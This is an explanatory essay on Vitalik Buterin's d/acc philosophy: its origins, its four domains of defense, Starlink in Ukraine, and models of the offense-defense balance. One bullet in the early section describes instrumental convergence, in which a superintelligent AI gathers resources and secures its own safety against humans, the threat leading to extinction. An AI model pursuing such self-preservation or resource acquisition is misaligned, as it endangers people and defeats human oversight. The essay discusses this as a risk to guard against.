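# d/acc: Vitalik Buterin's map of defensive technologies and what it says to build first

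## What d/acc is and where it came from

d/acc is the position that society should speed up technologies that help people protect themselves, provided those technologies do not concentrate power in a few hands. Vitalik Buterin, a programmer and co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum (a public ledger that many independent computers maintain together), introduced the name in an essay of November 27, 2023. The "acc" is short for acceleration, and the "d" stands for several words at once, chiefly defense and decentralization. Part of the position is a theory of how the means of attack and protection shape politics. The rest is closer to a building program, with vaccines, clean indoor air, secure software and fact-checking tools on it, which Buterin sorts into physical, bio, cyber and info defense.

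### The quarrel of autumn 2023

In October 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published a "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which opens with the words "We are being lied to" (quoted in Hagy, 2023, *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' says the myth of Frankenstein*). Andreessen wanted renewed enthusiasm for technology and for markets as the way to build it, and he rejected what he saw as an ideology of stagnation.

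He had allies in effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a younger movement for speeding up technological progress in general. A pseudonymous Twitter user, Beff Jezos, announced it in May 2022, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. In July 2022 its founders, Jezos and bayeslord, published *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which started from thermodynamics and described life as matter that rearranges itself to draw energy from its surroundings. Buterin (2023), in *My techno-optimism*, summed up the movement more simply as an appreciation of how much good technology has done and a wish to have more of it sooner.

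Their opponents feared that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual work, might kill everyone. Buterin cited a 2022 survey in which machine learning researchers themselves put the chance of this at 5 to 10 percent on average.

The dispute became a corporate conflict in November 2023, when the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Employees threatened to quit en masse, and Altman returned. According to Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, the term e/acc began to reach a mainstream audience around this time.

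Buterin published within days and drew a lesson from the affair that neither camp had emphasized. The board existed to stop the company from doing something catastrophic for profit, and he thought that intention was good. But in practice, he wrote, five unaccountable people had made a major decision based on secret information and refused to explain it, until the staff formed something like a union in support of the billionaire. He saw the same flaw in many plans to save the world, which give "a small group of people extreme and opaque power" and hope they use it well. d/acc began as an attempt to deal with dangerous technology without concentrating power in this way.

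### Direction as well as speed

Most of the 2023 essay's opening is a defense of technology that Andreessen could have endorsed. Buterin's main evidence is a chart of life expectancy over the past century. The two world wars, the Spanish flu and China's Great Leap Forward appear as dips, but the gains from better food, sanitation and medicine far outweigh them. Delaying technology therefore harms people too. Buterin agrees with e/acc that the US drug regulator is far too willing to hold up treatments, and says he finds arguments for slowing technology down uncomfortable even when he makes them himself.

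Buterin disagrees with the accelerationists about what produced the gains. The ozone layer is recovering because governments signed the Montreal Protocol. Solar panels became cheap after decades of work by engineers and funding from governments and companies, motivated by worry about the climate. In both cases people chose a goal and worked toward it, and Buterin concludes that the pursuit of profit alone will not lead technology in the right directions. The examples make a good case that deliberate choice can steer technology, but in both the harm was measurable and the remedy fairly clear. It is much harder to judge in advance whether an invention will help attackers or defenders.

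Buterin later used a cartoon of a boy on a road to explain how his view differs from the accelerationist's and the pessimist's. He described three versions of it in a 2024 interview with Rob Wiblin for 80,000 Hours, an organization that gives career advice. In the accelerationist version, a bear is chasing the boy and the only road leads to a bright castle, so he should run. In the pessimist's version, there is no bear, the road ahead leads to a dark castle, and the bright castle is behind the boy or beside him. In Buterin's version, the bear is chasing the boy toward a fork, with a bright castle down one branch and a dark one down the other, so he has to run but also has to choose the right branch.

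AI gets separate treatment. Many people who dismiss the danger put AI in a class with the printing press, the telephone and the airplane, inventions that upset the existing order and turned out well. Buterin thinks it may belong to a much smaller class, alongside the moment when humans surpassed the other apes, because it is a new kind of mind that could overtake ours. He gives several grounds for special care:

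- **Extinction.** Almost any goal gives a superintelligent system reasons to gather resources and to secure its own safety. The Earth is full of resources and humans are a threat to that safety. AI researchers call this pattern instrumental convergence.
- **Irrelevance.** Even a friendly superintelligence might leave people with nothing important to do. Buterin's word for humans in such a world is "pets".
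- **Tyranny.** Old empires could not watch everyone, and their armies needed soldiers who would obey. Automated surveillance and robot armies would remove both limits.

In 2023 Buterin put the chance of a terrible outcome such as extinction at about 10 percent, and in 2024 he told 80,000 Hours that he had lowered it to 8 or 9. One of his reasons was that AI progress over the past year had looked slower than the leap from 2022 to 2023. That reason has not held up, and his later writing reflects this. *Contra Scott on SURA* (Buterin, 2026) contrasts the chatbots of 2024 with AI proving the Riemann hypothesis in 2026.

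Buterin's d/acc is intended to resolve a conflict between the fear of extinction and the fear of tyranny. The obvious protection against a runaway AI is a powerful body that controls all AI, which is what people afraid of tyranny want to avoid. Buterin tested this with polls on three social media platforms, asking whether people would rather let one group monopolize advanced AI with a ten-year head start or delay it for everyone by ten years. He varied the monopolist between a corporation, a government and a multinational body. Delay won all nine polls, seven of them by at least two to one. The samples were small, and people who answer polls from a founder of Ethereum tend to distrust central authority. But Buterin points out in the interview that distrust of power extends well beyond libertarians. Someone content to see their own government run the world's AI may feel differently if the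 government is chosen at random from the major powers.

People on both sides of the debate over slowing AI down liked the essay. Wiblin thought it might be the only text that both Andreessen and a prominent account warning of AI doom had ever shared approvingly. The scientist and writer Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, credited it with joining ideas that people usually take to be in tension. Wiblin also suggested to Buterin that everyone may have liked the essay because it never took a side on whether to slow AI down. Buterin answered that policy has more than one dimension, and that he could do more good by telling people who want to build things what to build. That fairly describes the essay's purpose, but it doesn't answer Wiblin's point. Buterin conceded in January 2025 that the first essay had offered no specific strategy for slowing down dangerous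 technology.

### What the "d" stands for

In the 2023 essay, Buterin says the "d" can stand for defense, decentralization, democracy or differential. *d/acc: one year later* (Buterin, 2025) combines them into one phrase, "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration".

In d/acc, "defense" refers to the offense-defense balance, which compares the cost of attacking successfully with the cost of defending. Defense has the advantage if a thief must spend $10 to get past $1 of security, and loses it if $1 of malicious software gets past $10 of security. A defense-favoring technology shifts the balance toward the defender, so it helps people protect themselves more than it helps anyone harm them. Buterin uses "attack" very broadly, for anything done to people against their interests that they feel a need to react to, including invasion, spam, scams and the spread of a virus.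 This breadth lets one idea cover both air filters and cryptography, but it makes the balance harder to measure, because a ratio of costs is much better defined for a bank vault than for a rumor.

It is not always possible to classify an invention as favoring offense or defense. Buterin calls nuclear weapons offense-favoring and nuclear power neutral, though both rely on the same science, and he grants that a technology may play different roles over different periods of time. He compares the difficulty to arguments over whether taxes reduce or increase freedom, where people disagree about edge cases but still find the word "freedom" useful.

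"Differential" comes from differential technology development, the practice of making protective technologies arrive before dangerous ones. The idea has its roots in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and Buterin takes his explanation of it from a 2022 paper by Jonas Sandbrink and co-authors at Oxford. If, for example, cheap tools for designing a deadly virus appear ten years before anyone can produce a new vaccine within a month, the world is exposed for those ten years. If the vaccine system comes first, it is ready when the danger arrives. Both orders produce the same inventions, so a person can favor the safer one without believing that humanity can suppress any technology forever. People can reach the safer order by speeding up protective inventions or by delaying dangerous ones, and in 2023 Buterin put nearly all his effort into speeding up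 protective ones.

Buterin adds "decentralized and democratic" to the Oxford idea. He tells effective altruists that d/acc is a re-branding of differential technology development with more emphasis on liberal and democratic values, and tells members of e/acc that it is a more selective version of e/acc. The selectiveness matters for military technology, which many in e/acc support enthusiastically. Buterin could see why in 2023, when American weapons were helping to defend Ukraine. But he argues that being enthusiastic about weapons in general means betting that the strongest military power will be on the right side of most conflicts, now and in the future, and he would rather have tools that remain safe when the wrong people are in charge.

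### Dropping one element at a time

In the 2025 essay, Buterin shows why the elements belong together by removing each in turn and looking at the philosophy that remains.

Without defense, d/acc would be a decentralized e/acc that builds everything and spreads it widely. Buterin finds this attitude among enthusiasts for "decentralized AI" and some people who call themselves d/acc but describe their focus as "OFFENSE". He argues that decentralization without defense destroys itself. Spreading power may stop a particular faction from ruling the world, but if attacking is easy, everyone faces a constant risk of catastrophe, and eventually someone offers protection and stays in power permanently. He adds that spreading ownership of AIs does nothing for humans as a group if the AIs end up holding the power.

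Without decentralization, d/acc would be safety through central control. The extreme case is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's scenario in which everybody wears a "freedom tag" that streams video and sound to machines for inspection. Buterin is equally interested in milder cases, such as biotech companies that resist public scrutiny of their products. He objects that the danger often comes from the center, and he cites Covid as evidence. Research funded by major governments may have started the pandemic. The World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus travels through the air. Mandates for vaccines and social distancing provoked a political backlash that could last for decades.

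These examples vary in strength. Buterin says only "may" about the origin of the virus, while the delay over airborne spread is a clearer institutional failure and bears directly on his case for clean indoor air. Together, the examples show that central bodies make grave mistakes, but not that decentralized ones make fewer, which would require a comparison. Buterin makes the more cautious claim that a decentralized approach copes better with risks that come "from the center itself".

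The alternative to acceleration is to slow down, either by restraining technology or by deliberately shrinking the economy. Buterin first objects that this would give up too much, since growth and invention have done so much good. He also thinks a slowdown cannot last in a non-totalitarian world, because whoever cheats most cleverly pulls ahead. He grants that such strategies have partly succeeded, as with the effort to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, but says they "cannot work forever".

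Buterin supports slowing AI in some circumstances. The same essay includes a proposal to cut the world's computing power sharply for a year or two in an emergency. Six months later, in *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) wrote that superintelligence would be less risky in ten years than in three, and less risky still in thirty. He objects to slowdown as a permanent plan for technology in general, but thinks a delay is worth having if people use it to build defenses.

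All three contrasts rest on Buterin's claim that decentralized, democratic and liberal societies do best where defense is easy, and that where it is hard, the usual result is war followed by rule of the strongest. His favorite examples are mountainous Switzerland and the stateless peoples of Zomia, a highland region of Southeast Asia. If he is right, building defenses and spreading power are parts of the same project; otherwise, they are separate goals that may sometimes conflict.

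### The main texts

- **November 27, 2023, *My techno-optimism*.** Buterin introduces the name, the argument for defense and the first list of technologies.
- **January 5, 2025, *d/acc: one year later*.** He sets out the contrasts above, adds tools for flourishing to the tools for survival, and takes up the possibility that superintelligence is near.
- **July 10, 2025, *My response to AI 2027*.** He answers a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others in which a superintelligent AI may wipe out humanity by 2030, and argues that they leave out what defenders could build in the meantime.
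- **November 28, 2026, *Contra Scott on SURA*.** He argues against a plan, which Alexander defends, for safety-minded AI companies to race ahead of their rivals and spend the lead on making their AI safe.

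## The four domains of defense and the axis added in 2025

Buterin maps the technologies he wants to speed up, which range from air filters to betting markets. The first version of the map, from November 2023, has four domains of defense. In January 2025 he added an axis that extends the map from tools that protect people to tools that help them flourish and cooperate.

### How the map divides the world

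Buterin first separates the world of atoms (physical) from the world of bits (digital). He then divides each world in two, using a different test for each.

Buterin divides defense in the world of atoms by scale. Physical defense covers the large scale, including defense in the ordinary sense, such as systems that shoot down missiles, and infrastructure that keeps working when supply chains fail. Bio defense covers the small scale. It is mainly protection against pandemics, though Buterin expects it to include nanotechnology later.

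Buterin divides defense in the world of bits by how hard it is "to agree, in principle, who the attacker is". Cyber defense covers cases where reasonable people agree, such as someone breaking into a digital wallet or flooding a website with traffic to knock it offline. Info defense covers cases where they disagree, as they often do about misinformation.

| Domain | Where it applies | Some of Buterin's examples |
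|---|---|---|
| Physical defense | Atoms, large scale | Resilient infrastructure, missile defense, settlements off Earth |
| Bio defense | Atoms, small scale | Vaccines, air filtering, early detection of epidemics |
| Cyber defense | Bits, attacker clear | Encryption, hardened operating systems, zero-knowledge proofs (which let people prove a fact without revealing anything else) |
| Info defense | Bits, attacker disputed | Community Notes, prediction markets, warnings about scams |

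Buterin told 80,000 Hours that the line between cyber and info defense was possibly his own invention. The distinction matters in practice because the two domains need different kinds of evidence. Engineers can often prove mathematically that a cyber defense works as intended, but nobody can prove mathematically that a news story misleads its readers, so info defense has to draw on the judgment of many people. Buterin wants it to work without the usual alternative, an authority that decides what is true and enforces its view. He points out that some claims confidently labeled as misinformation later turned out to be true. Even the word "scam" is open to dispute, since he said some devoted Bitcoin supporters would proudly apply it to Ethereum and to him.

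### Cases that test the boundaries

The test for bits depends on what people think, so an attack can move from one domain to the other even if the technology doesn't change.

Buterin discusses spam under cyber defense. Almost nobody wants fake pharmacy advertisements, but a political party's mass mailing may interest one recipient and infuriate another. A system that makes bulk messaging expensive can reduce the volume without anyone judging the content. If filtering requires deciding which political messages are unwelcome, the problem belongs to info defense.

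Some operations start in one domain and finish in the other. Suppose a hacker breaks into a politician's email and publishes authentic messages. The break-in is a matter for cyber defense, and better security could have prevented it. But once the messages are public, there is no falsehood to correct, and people will disagree about whether the publisher exposed wrongdoing or manipulated an election by choosing what to release.

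A voice-clone scam is harder to classify under Buterin's definition. A caller uses AI to imitate a woman's voice and asks her father for money. Buterin lists scams, deepfakes and fraud under info defense, yet anyone who knew the facts would agree that the caller is the attacker, which by his own test makes this a cyber case. The father doesn't know the facts. Info defense therefore combines two problems, recognizing an attacker in the moment and agreeing on whether someone is an attacker. A family password would solve only the first. Buterin partly acknowledged this in 2023, when he called scams an intermediate case. The producers of his interview went further in their summary, giving fraud as their example of unambiguously hostile information.

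Censorship of a contested claim falls under info defense because each side regards the other as the attacker. If a platform removes a post about a medicine's side effects, its moderators believe they are protecting readers, and the author believes the platform is suppressing the truth. Classifying the dispute this way doesn't help resolve it, but it does explain why Buterin favors tools such as Community Notes, which identify agreement between people who usually disagree, over a central body that rules on each claim.

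The same kind of dispute occurs in the physical world, although Buterin uses it to divide only the digital one. A drone that guards a border clearly belongs to physical defense, but it can also cross the border, and the countries on either side may disagree about where the border runs. Nielsen notes that many countries with nuclear weapons have described them as defensive. He also shows that defining a technology as offensive whenever one group can use it to kill another would make even vaccines offensive, because a group can kill people by withholding them. He finds it clearer to ask whose interest a technology serves, but he adds that people who mislead others often sincerely believe it is for the others' good.

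### Survive and thrive

Tools for cooperation fit awkwardly into the first version of the map. Defense protects well-meaning people from malicious ones, or sometimes from nature, but a tool such as pol.is, which helps a divided community find points of agreement, is useful even when nobody is attacking. In 2023 Buterin put these tools in a separate section on social technology beyond the "defense" framing, calling this "democracy acceleration" rather than making it a fifth domain. He admitted that critics could fairly accuse him of shoehorning them in.

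He returned to the problem in 2025. Safety and decentralization are not enough, Buterin wrote, without some idea of what people should do with them. His first essay had offered such ideas in two places: in its discussion of social tools, and in a proposal to join human minds more and more closely with AI through brain-computer interfaces, devices that pass signals directly between a brain and a machine. But these passages felt disconnected from the case for defense. He connected them by adding an axis that runs from "survive" to "thrive" and crosses all the domains. To support it, he gave examples of closely related work that serves both ends:

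| Science or technology | Survive | Thrive |
|---|---|---|
| Research on viruses that persist in the body | Treating long Covid | Possibly slowing aging |
| Small, cheap medical imaging | Treating tiny blood clots, persistent viruses and cancers | Brain-computer interfaces |
| Tools that find agreement between opposing groups | Community Notes, for hostile settings | pol.is, for fairly cooperative settings |
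| Prediction markets, where people bet on future events | Forecasting amid conflict | Forecasting among people who cooperate |
| Zero-knowledge proofs and related methods | Protecting privacy | Making more data available to science |
| Solar power and batteries | Electricity that survives disruption | Clean economic growth |

The connections vary in strength. Solar power plainly does both jobs. The link from long Covid to aging depends on early signs that persistent viruses may also contribute to Alzheimer's disease, and on the further guess that they play a similar role throughout the body.

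In most of these examples the same technology appears at both ends, so the axis sorts uses of technology rather than inventions. This helps Buterin's program, because people will buy a solar panel for cheap electricity and get the protection as well. But it also makes the map less selective, because almost any useful product helps somebody thrive, and a company could claim a place on the map without protecting anyone.

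Buterin had already seen something like this happen among Ethereum developers. He told 80,000 Hours that after he recommends a direction, people change perhaps 10 percent of what they do and spend the other 90 percent describing their existing work as part of his vision. *d/acc Market Map* (Owocki, 2026) shows how broad the thrive end can become. Kevin Owocki, a co-founder of the open-source funder Gitcoin, kept only the map's divisions between atoms and bits and between survive and thrive, dropping the one between cyber and info defense. His directory includes a maker of sensors that detect airborne pathogens, but also exchanges and issuers of digital dollars. Gitcoin itself concedes on one of its pages that nobody has checked which projects deliver on their defensive claims and which are "acceleration wearing a defensive mask".

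Besides the new axis, Buterin describes ways in which one subject area depends on another:

- **Brain-computer interfaces and info defense.** People might use the interfaces to communicate their thoughts and intentions in much more detail, which could help them to understand one another and work together.
- **Biotechnology and privacy.** Much medical research needs people to share their data. Many will refuse unless they are confident that researchers will use it for one purpose only, and cryptography can give them that assurance.
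- **Collaboration tools and everything else.** Groups can use these tools to coordinate funding for work in any of the domains.

The second dependency is the most concrete, because researchers already need the data and cryptographers already have some of the methods. Owocki adds that the digital world also depends on the physical one. Digital coordination needs a stable electricity supply, and a good online identity system cannot make up for a fragile grid.

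### What has no place on the map

None of Buterin's four domains covers AI alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue the goals people intend. The domains include defenses against things a hostile AI might do, such as breaking into computers or designing a virus, but these defenses would not make the AI less inclined to attack. The gap exists because Buterin sorts defenses by the kind of attack they stop, which leaves no place for work on the attacker's motives. After describing the domains in 2023, he wrote that he had still not addressed "the big elephant in the room", superintelligent AI, and he discussed it separately. He argued that joining humans with machines might be a safer route to alignment, because people would take part in each decision and hand less of the planning to the AI. The map now includes brain-computer interfaces at its thrive end, but it still does not include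 research on the motives of independent AI systems.

Organizers of d/acc events have drawn the field's boundaries slightly differently. In November 2024, Devcon, the Ethereum developers' conference, held a day of d/acc talks that opened with *The d/acc Vision* (Buterin, 2024). The day's themes included physical resilience, bio defense, crypto security and public epistemics (tools that help the public work out what is true), but also decentralized AI, neurotechnology and longevity. When Buterin listed the pillars of d/acc two months later, he kept neurotechnology and left out decentralized AI.

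Nielsen identifies another gap in Buterin's map, which guides what people should build and so has no place for knowledge they should avoid. He worries about "recipes for ruin", technologies that could threaten civilization and that almost anyone could make once they knew how. If such recipes exist, the only reliable protection may be for nobody to discover them. Nielsen thinks d/acc is very sensible if no such recipes exist, but only a good start if they do.

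Other proposed additions are less fundamental. Gitcoin reports that the writer Daniel Schmachtenberger wants a third axis for energy, arguing that powerful interests distort the energy system in ways that are neither purely physical nor purely digital. Buterin puts energy under physical defense, as one of several kinds of infrastructure he thinks people neglect.

### Resilient infrastructure

In the large-scale physical domain, Buterin calls resilient infrastructure the "most underrated defensive technology", ahead of missile shields. He wants people to be able to survive, and even live comfortably, with little or no help from long international supply chains. He also sees a low risk that anyone could use such tools to attack; a water purifier or a store of grain, for example, is almost purely defensive.

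His main evidence comes from nuclear war. Buterin wrote in 2023 that most of the deaths would probably come from broken supply chains rather than the initial blast and radiation, and he told 80,000 Hours that basically everyone agrees on this. The best-known estimate, published in *Nature Food* in 2022 by Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues, supports only part of the claim. They assumed that burning cities would send a certain amount of soot into the upper atmosphere, and used a climate model to calculate how much it would cool and darken the Earth. They then used crop and fishery models to estimate how many people each country could still feed if countries stopped trading food. In their largest scenario, a war between the United States and Russia, about 360 million people would die from the direct effects and more than 5 billion could die of hunger within about two years. A war between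 India and Pakistan could starve more than 2 billion.

On these figures, Buterin is right that indirect deaths could far outnumber direct ones. But the famine begins with failed harvests, and broken trade makes it worse for countries that import food. Soot that dims the sun would also reduce the output of solar panels and vegetable gardens, so a self-sufficient village could lose its food and much of its power at the same time. Stored food, and food that people can produce in the cold and dark, would be more useful. The totals depend heavily on how much soot would rise high enough to stay in the atmosphere, which scientists dispute.

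Buterin's argument about supply chains applies more directly to disasters that leave the harvest intact, such as a blockade, a smaller war or a long grid failure. Solar power and batteries are well suited to these. In his 80,000 Hours interview, he asked whether people could build "the Starlink of electricity", with independent solar power for every home and village, and then asked the same about food and vaccines. In the forum thread *Gitcoin d/acc 2026 Funding Initiative*, one contributor wants to go further by making localism a core part of d/acc, because defense still relies so much on brittle global supply chains.

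*Reply to Vitalik on d/acc* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that small groups can use solar panels but only large groups can make them. The same is true of many products that seem decentralized, and a country that tries to make everything itself from raw materials discovers the bottlenecks. This is correct about manufacturing, but a household needs the factory only when it buys a panel and when it replaces one, usually decades later. In between, the panel produces electricity whatever happens to the factory. The other equipment can be a weaker point, since batteries wear out sooner and a manufacturer may be able to disable an internet-connected inverter, the device that converts a panel's output for household use.

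Owocki finds that decentralized energy and backup manufacturing have progressed more slowly than digital tools, where the Ethereum community alone has produced dozens of working systems. This is not very surprising, since so many of the movement's first supporters were programmers.

Buterin also counts settlements on other planets as physical defense, because a few self-sufficient people living elsewhere would make humanity harder to wipe out. Until a settlement can make its own air, food and spare parts, it depends on supplies from Earth and would not outlive a collapse there. Buterin allows that the full plan may prove unviable for now, but argues that methods of self-sufficient living developed for space could still be useful on Earth. This is a reasonable case for the research, though people could develop most of the same methods more cheaply without leaving Earth. His most distant suggestion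 is to copy human minds into computers, so that keeping a backup would protect a person from physical harm.

### Starlink in Ukraine

Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, is Buterin's favorite working example of resilient infrastructure. A user needs a small terminal and electricity, and the satellites replace much of the local network of cables and towers that an enemy could destroy. Buterin wrote in 2023 that services like it had been crucial in keeping Ukraine connected during the Russian invasion.

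The Russian army found Starlink useful too. Russia evaded US sanctions by buying terminals on the black market, according to *Russian drones use Starlink, but Ukraine has plan to block their Internet*. In Reuters' *Starlink used by Russian forces deactivated on battlefield, Ukraine says* (2026), Ukrainian officials said Russia used thousands of terminals, and military analysts said this made Russian communications mobile and hard to disrupt. Russian developers then began to mount terminals on drones in large numbers. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia's Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* reports that this let Russian pilots fly their drones farther and threaten supply lines well behind the Ukrainian front.

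Ukraine asked SpaceX for help. SpaceX could not simply shut down the network over the battlefield because both armies depended on it (The Washington Times, 2026). Instead, Ukraine drew up a "white list" of its own terminals, and SpaceX disconnected the rest. The Institute for the Study of War dates the block to February 1, 2026, while OSW (2026), a Polish research center, gives February 5.

One Ukrainian official said the cutoff was a disaster for Moscow and had disrupted Russian assaults in many areas. The Insider's *No connection* reports that Ukraine followed it with its most successful offensive since the summer of 2023, retaking more than 200 square kilometers. The timing suggests that the loss of Starlink mattered, but it was not decisive everywhere, since OSW's account of the same days records Russian gains in the cities of Kostiantynivka and Kupiansk.

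SpaceX has also used its control to restrict Ukraine. It limits where Starlink works and has taken steps to stop the Ukrainian military from using the service with drones. Elsewhere in his 2023 essay, Buterin warns about this kind of power under the name "weaponized interdependence." He argues that modern technology runs through a few choke points, and that whoever operates them can spy on people or shut them out. He does not apply the warning to Starlink, although it fits well.

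In this case the two halves of d/acc conflict. Starlink protects a country from the destruction of its cables, but one company decides who may connect. Without that power, SpaceX could not have restricted Ukraine's use of the network or disconnected the Russian drones. Disconnecting the drones, the intervention that helped the defender most, required the central control that Buterin wants technology to do without. Several competing satellite networks would leave a country less exposed to a single owner's decisions, but they would also give an invader more places to buy a connection. Solar panels also look like a better model than Starlink for the infrastructure Buterin has in mind, since their owners do not need a company's continuing permission to use them.

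### Buterin's doubts about military technology

Buterin's idea of physical defense can include weapons. In 2023 he mentioned missile shields, including a new Ukrainian system. In the interview with 80,000 Hours he praised Ukraine's success in cheaply destroying about a quarter of Russia's Black Sea Fleet without a real navy. He said it might be a good thing if technology made every island impossible to attack.

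Buterin is much less comfortable with military technology as a field to work in. People may enter it to help Ukraine, he said, and a year later "something completely different" is happening in Gaza, and nobody knows where their inventions will be used five years after that. The example supports his earlier objection to e/acc, that enthusiasm for weapons is a bet on one military power.

By 2025, Buterin had come to see militaries as a likely source of catastrophe. He wrote that if a superintelligent AI causes a disaster, the people responsible will most likely be in the military. He cited the past half-century of biosecurity, in which militaries had proved willing to do "scary things" and prone to mistakes, and the rapid spread of military AI in Ukraine and Gaza.

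These are good reasons to be careful about who will own a weapon in the future, but they leave a gap in his account of physical defense. Solar panels and stored food can help a town outlast a siege, but a country facing invasion also needs something that can stop an army. The natural compromise would be to develop weapons that are good at holding territory and poor at taking it, such as sea mines and short-range air defenses. Even then, the line between defense and offense is hard to draw. Ukraine, for example, protected its coast partly by sending explosive drone boats across the Black Sea to strike Russian ships in port.

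## Does defense-favoring technology make the world safer and freer?

Ukraine's drone boats protected one coast by attacking ships on another, so it is fair to doubt whether anyone can sort technologies into defensive and offensive ones. d/acc depends on that sorting and on several further claims. Buterin never sets them out as a list, but his argument needs all of these:

1. Technologies differ in whom they favor, attackers or defenders.
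2. The world is safer where defense is easy.
3. The world is also freer where defense is easy.
4. People can deliberately steer technology toward defense.
5. People can build these defenses without handing power to a central authority.

One can accept some of the claims without the others. For example, someone who doubts that defense-favoring technology makes the world freer could still want to pay for vaccines, but would have less reason to object to a single government controlling them.

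### Telling defense from offense

*Cooperation under the Security Dilemma*, a 1978 article by the political scientist Robert Jervis, gave the standard account of the dilemma. A state that arms to protect itself often frightens its neighbors, who arm in turn, until all of them have spent more without becoming safer. Jervis thought the severity of the dilemma depended on whether attacking or defending is easier, and on whether observers can tell a force built for attack from one built for defense. If attacking is easier and the two kinds of force look alike, even peaceful states have a reason to strike first. If defending is easier and defensive forces look different, a state can protect itself without alarming others.

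Buterin writes mostly about making defense easier, but his program also needs people to be able to tell defensive tools from offensive ones, so that they can choose which to fund. Jervis showed how hard this can be. He pointed out that Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without anti-aircraft missiles to cover its advancing troops, though such missiles seem purely defensive because they have to wait for the enemy's planes to arrive. He still thought some distinctions held, such as the one between a fixed fortification and a mobile force.

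AI is harder to classify as offensive or defensive than missiles are. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, treat advanced AI systems as dual-use, meaning the same abilities can harm or protect. Software that predicts protein shapes can help a chemist find a drug or help someone design a harmful biological agent. A single system can also favor attackers in one field and defenders in another. Corsi and colleagues think attackers often begin with an advantage, because exploiting one weakness takes less coordination than protecting everything. For example, one person can make a deepfake with easily available tools, while countering it takes detection software, cooperation between platforms and constant updating.

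Buterin replies that ambiguous cases do not refute the principle, any more than they refute the concept of freedom. This works if the hard cases are few or unimportant. Air filters, grain stores and encryption are fairly easy to classify, but AI and missile shields are hard, and far more money goes into them. In 2025 Buterin wrote that the tools he wants should work better for building and protecting than for destroying. This helps a little, because a tool does not have to be purely defensive to qualify. A face mask passes this test easily, but the result for a general-purpose AI system depends on how it is used. The claim that technologies differ in whom they favor is therefore sound for many specific tools, but much weaker for the general-purpose inventions that worry people most.

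### How the balance shifts as both sides invest

The amount an attacker must spend to overcome each dollar of defense may change as both sides invest more, although Buterin's example of a thief who must spend $10 to get past $1 of security makes the ratio sound fixed. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) explain why by examining what happens when both sides invest more and nothing else changes. If an attacker needs $3 million to overcome $1 million of defenses, it doesn't follow that $6 million would overcome $2 million.

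In the simplest case, a wall along half a border is worth little because the attacker can go around it, so building the second half much more than doubles its value. The Maginot Line, France's fortifications before the Second World War, did not cover the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany planned its invasion to take advantage of the gap. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that the defense would have done notably better if both sides had had twice the resources.

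In their model of an invasion, adding troops to both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later. Suppose a front has ten points where an attack might come, each with room for one unit of troops, and the attacker needs more than twice the defender's strength at a point to break through. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come and spreads out evenly, while the attacker concentrates. If each side has one unit, the attacker meets only a tenth of a unit and gets 0.8 of its own through. With two or three units on each side, 1.2 get through, and with four, 0.8 do. With five, the defender has half a unit at every point, and nothing gets through.

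Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in the search for software flaws. An attacker can use a flaw only if the defender has not already found and fixed it. When both sides search only a little, they tend to find different flaws, so more searching gives the attacker more to use. But the number of flaws is finite, and a thorough defender eventually finds nearly all of them.

In a toy model, a program has 10 flaws, each side independently finds any given flaw with probability *p*, and the defender patches every flaw it finds. The attacker can use a flaw if it finds the flaw and the defender doesn't, which happens with probability *p*(1 − *p*). The attacker therefore has at least one usable flaw with probability 1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *p*))^10.

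| Toy model: chance that each side finds a given flaw | Average number of usable flaws | Chance that the attacker has at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 | 9% |
| 10% | 0.9 | 61% |
| 50% | 2.5 | 94% |
| 90% | 0.9 | 61% |
| 95% | 0.5 | 39% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 9% |

In the toy model, the danger is greatest when each side finds half the flaws. If both sides start at 10 percent and improve together, the defender is worse off than at the start until they pass 90 percent. AI may give attackers and defenders the same tools for finding flaws at about the same time. Buterin argued in his interview with 80,000 Hours that if everyone had an open-source bug finder of unlimited ability, developers would run it before publishing any code, and the likely result would be code without bugs. The model has the same end result, but it suggests that the danger may increase before it disappears.

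The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If the defender finds 90 percent of the flaws and the attacker only half, the attacker's chance of having a usable flaw falls to 40 percent. If those rates are swapped, the chance rises above 99 percent. Patching matters just as much. If both sides find 99 percent of the flaws but the defender fixes only half of those it finds, the attacker is almost certain to have a way in.

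Garfinkel and Dafoe add two complications. Automated tools may tend to find the same flaws, which would leave the attacker fewer flaws that the defender had missed. But programmers keep introducing new flaws, so the defender has to find them faster than they appear.

In an article for War on the Rocks, the two suggest that the pattern can help predict shifts in a wide range of fields. It holds only if defenses have gaps when investment is low, the defender can eventually cover every point, an attack on a fully covered point almost always fails, and an attack that fails at every point fails as a whole.

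Missile defense probably does not meet these conditions. Suppose each interceptor has an 80 percent chance of stopping its target. If an attacker fires ten missiles and the defender fires ten interceptors, two missiles get through on average. With a hundred of each, 20 get through. A ship can't solve this by surrounding itself with a wall of interceptors, because they would get in each other's way. Missile shields, which Buterin counts as physical defense, may therefore protect less well as both sides buy more weapons. Swarms of defensive drones might do better, since drones can hover and coordinate, but Garfinkel and Dafoe call this far from certain.

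A technology that can eventually protect every weak point is therefore a better investment than one that never can, even if both count as defensive. Paying for half the coverage may achieve very little.

### Whether easier defense means less harm

Buterin argues that a defense-favoring world is safer because fewer people die, attacks destroy less of value, and people waste less time on conflict. If the number of attacks stays the same, this is nearly true by definition. It is less obvious that people will start fewer attacks, or that every step toward defense is an improvement.

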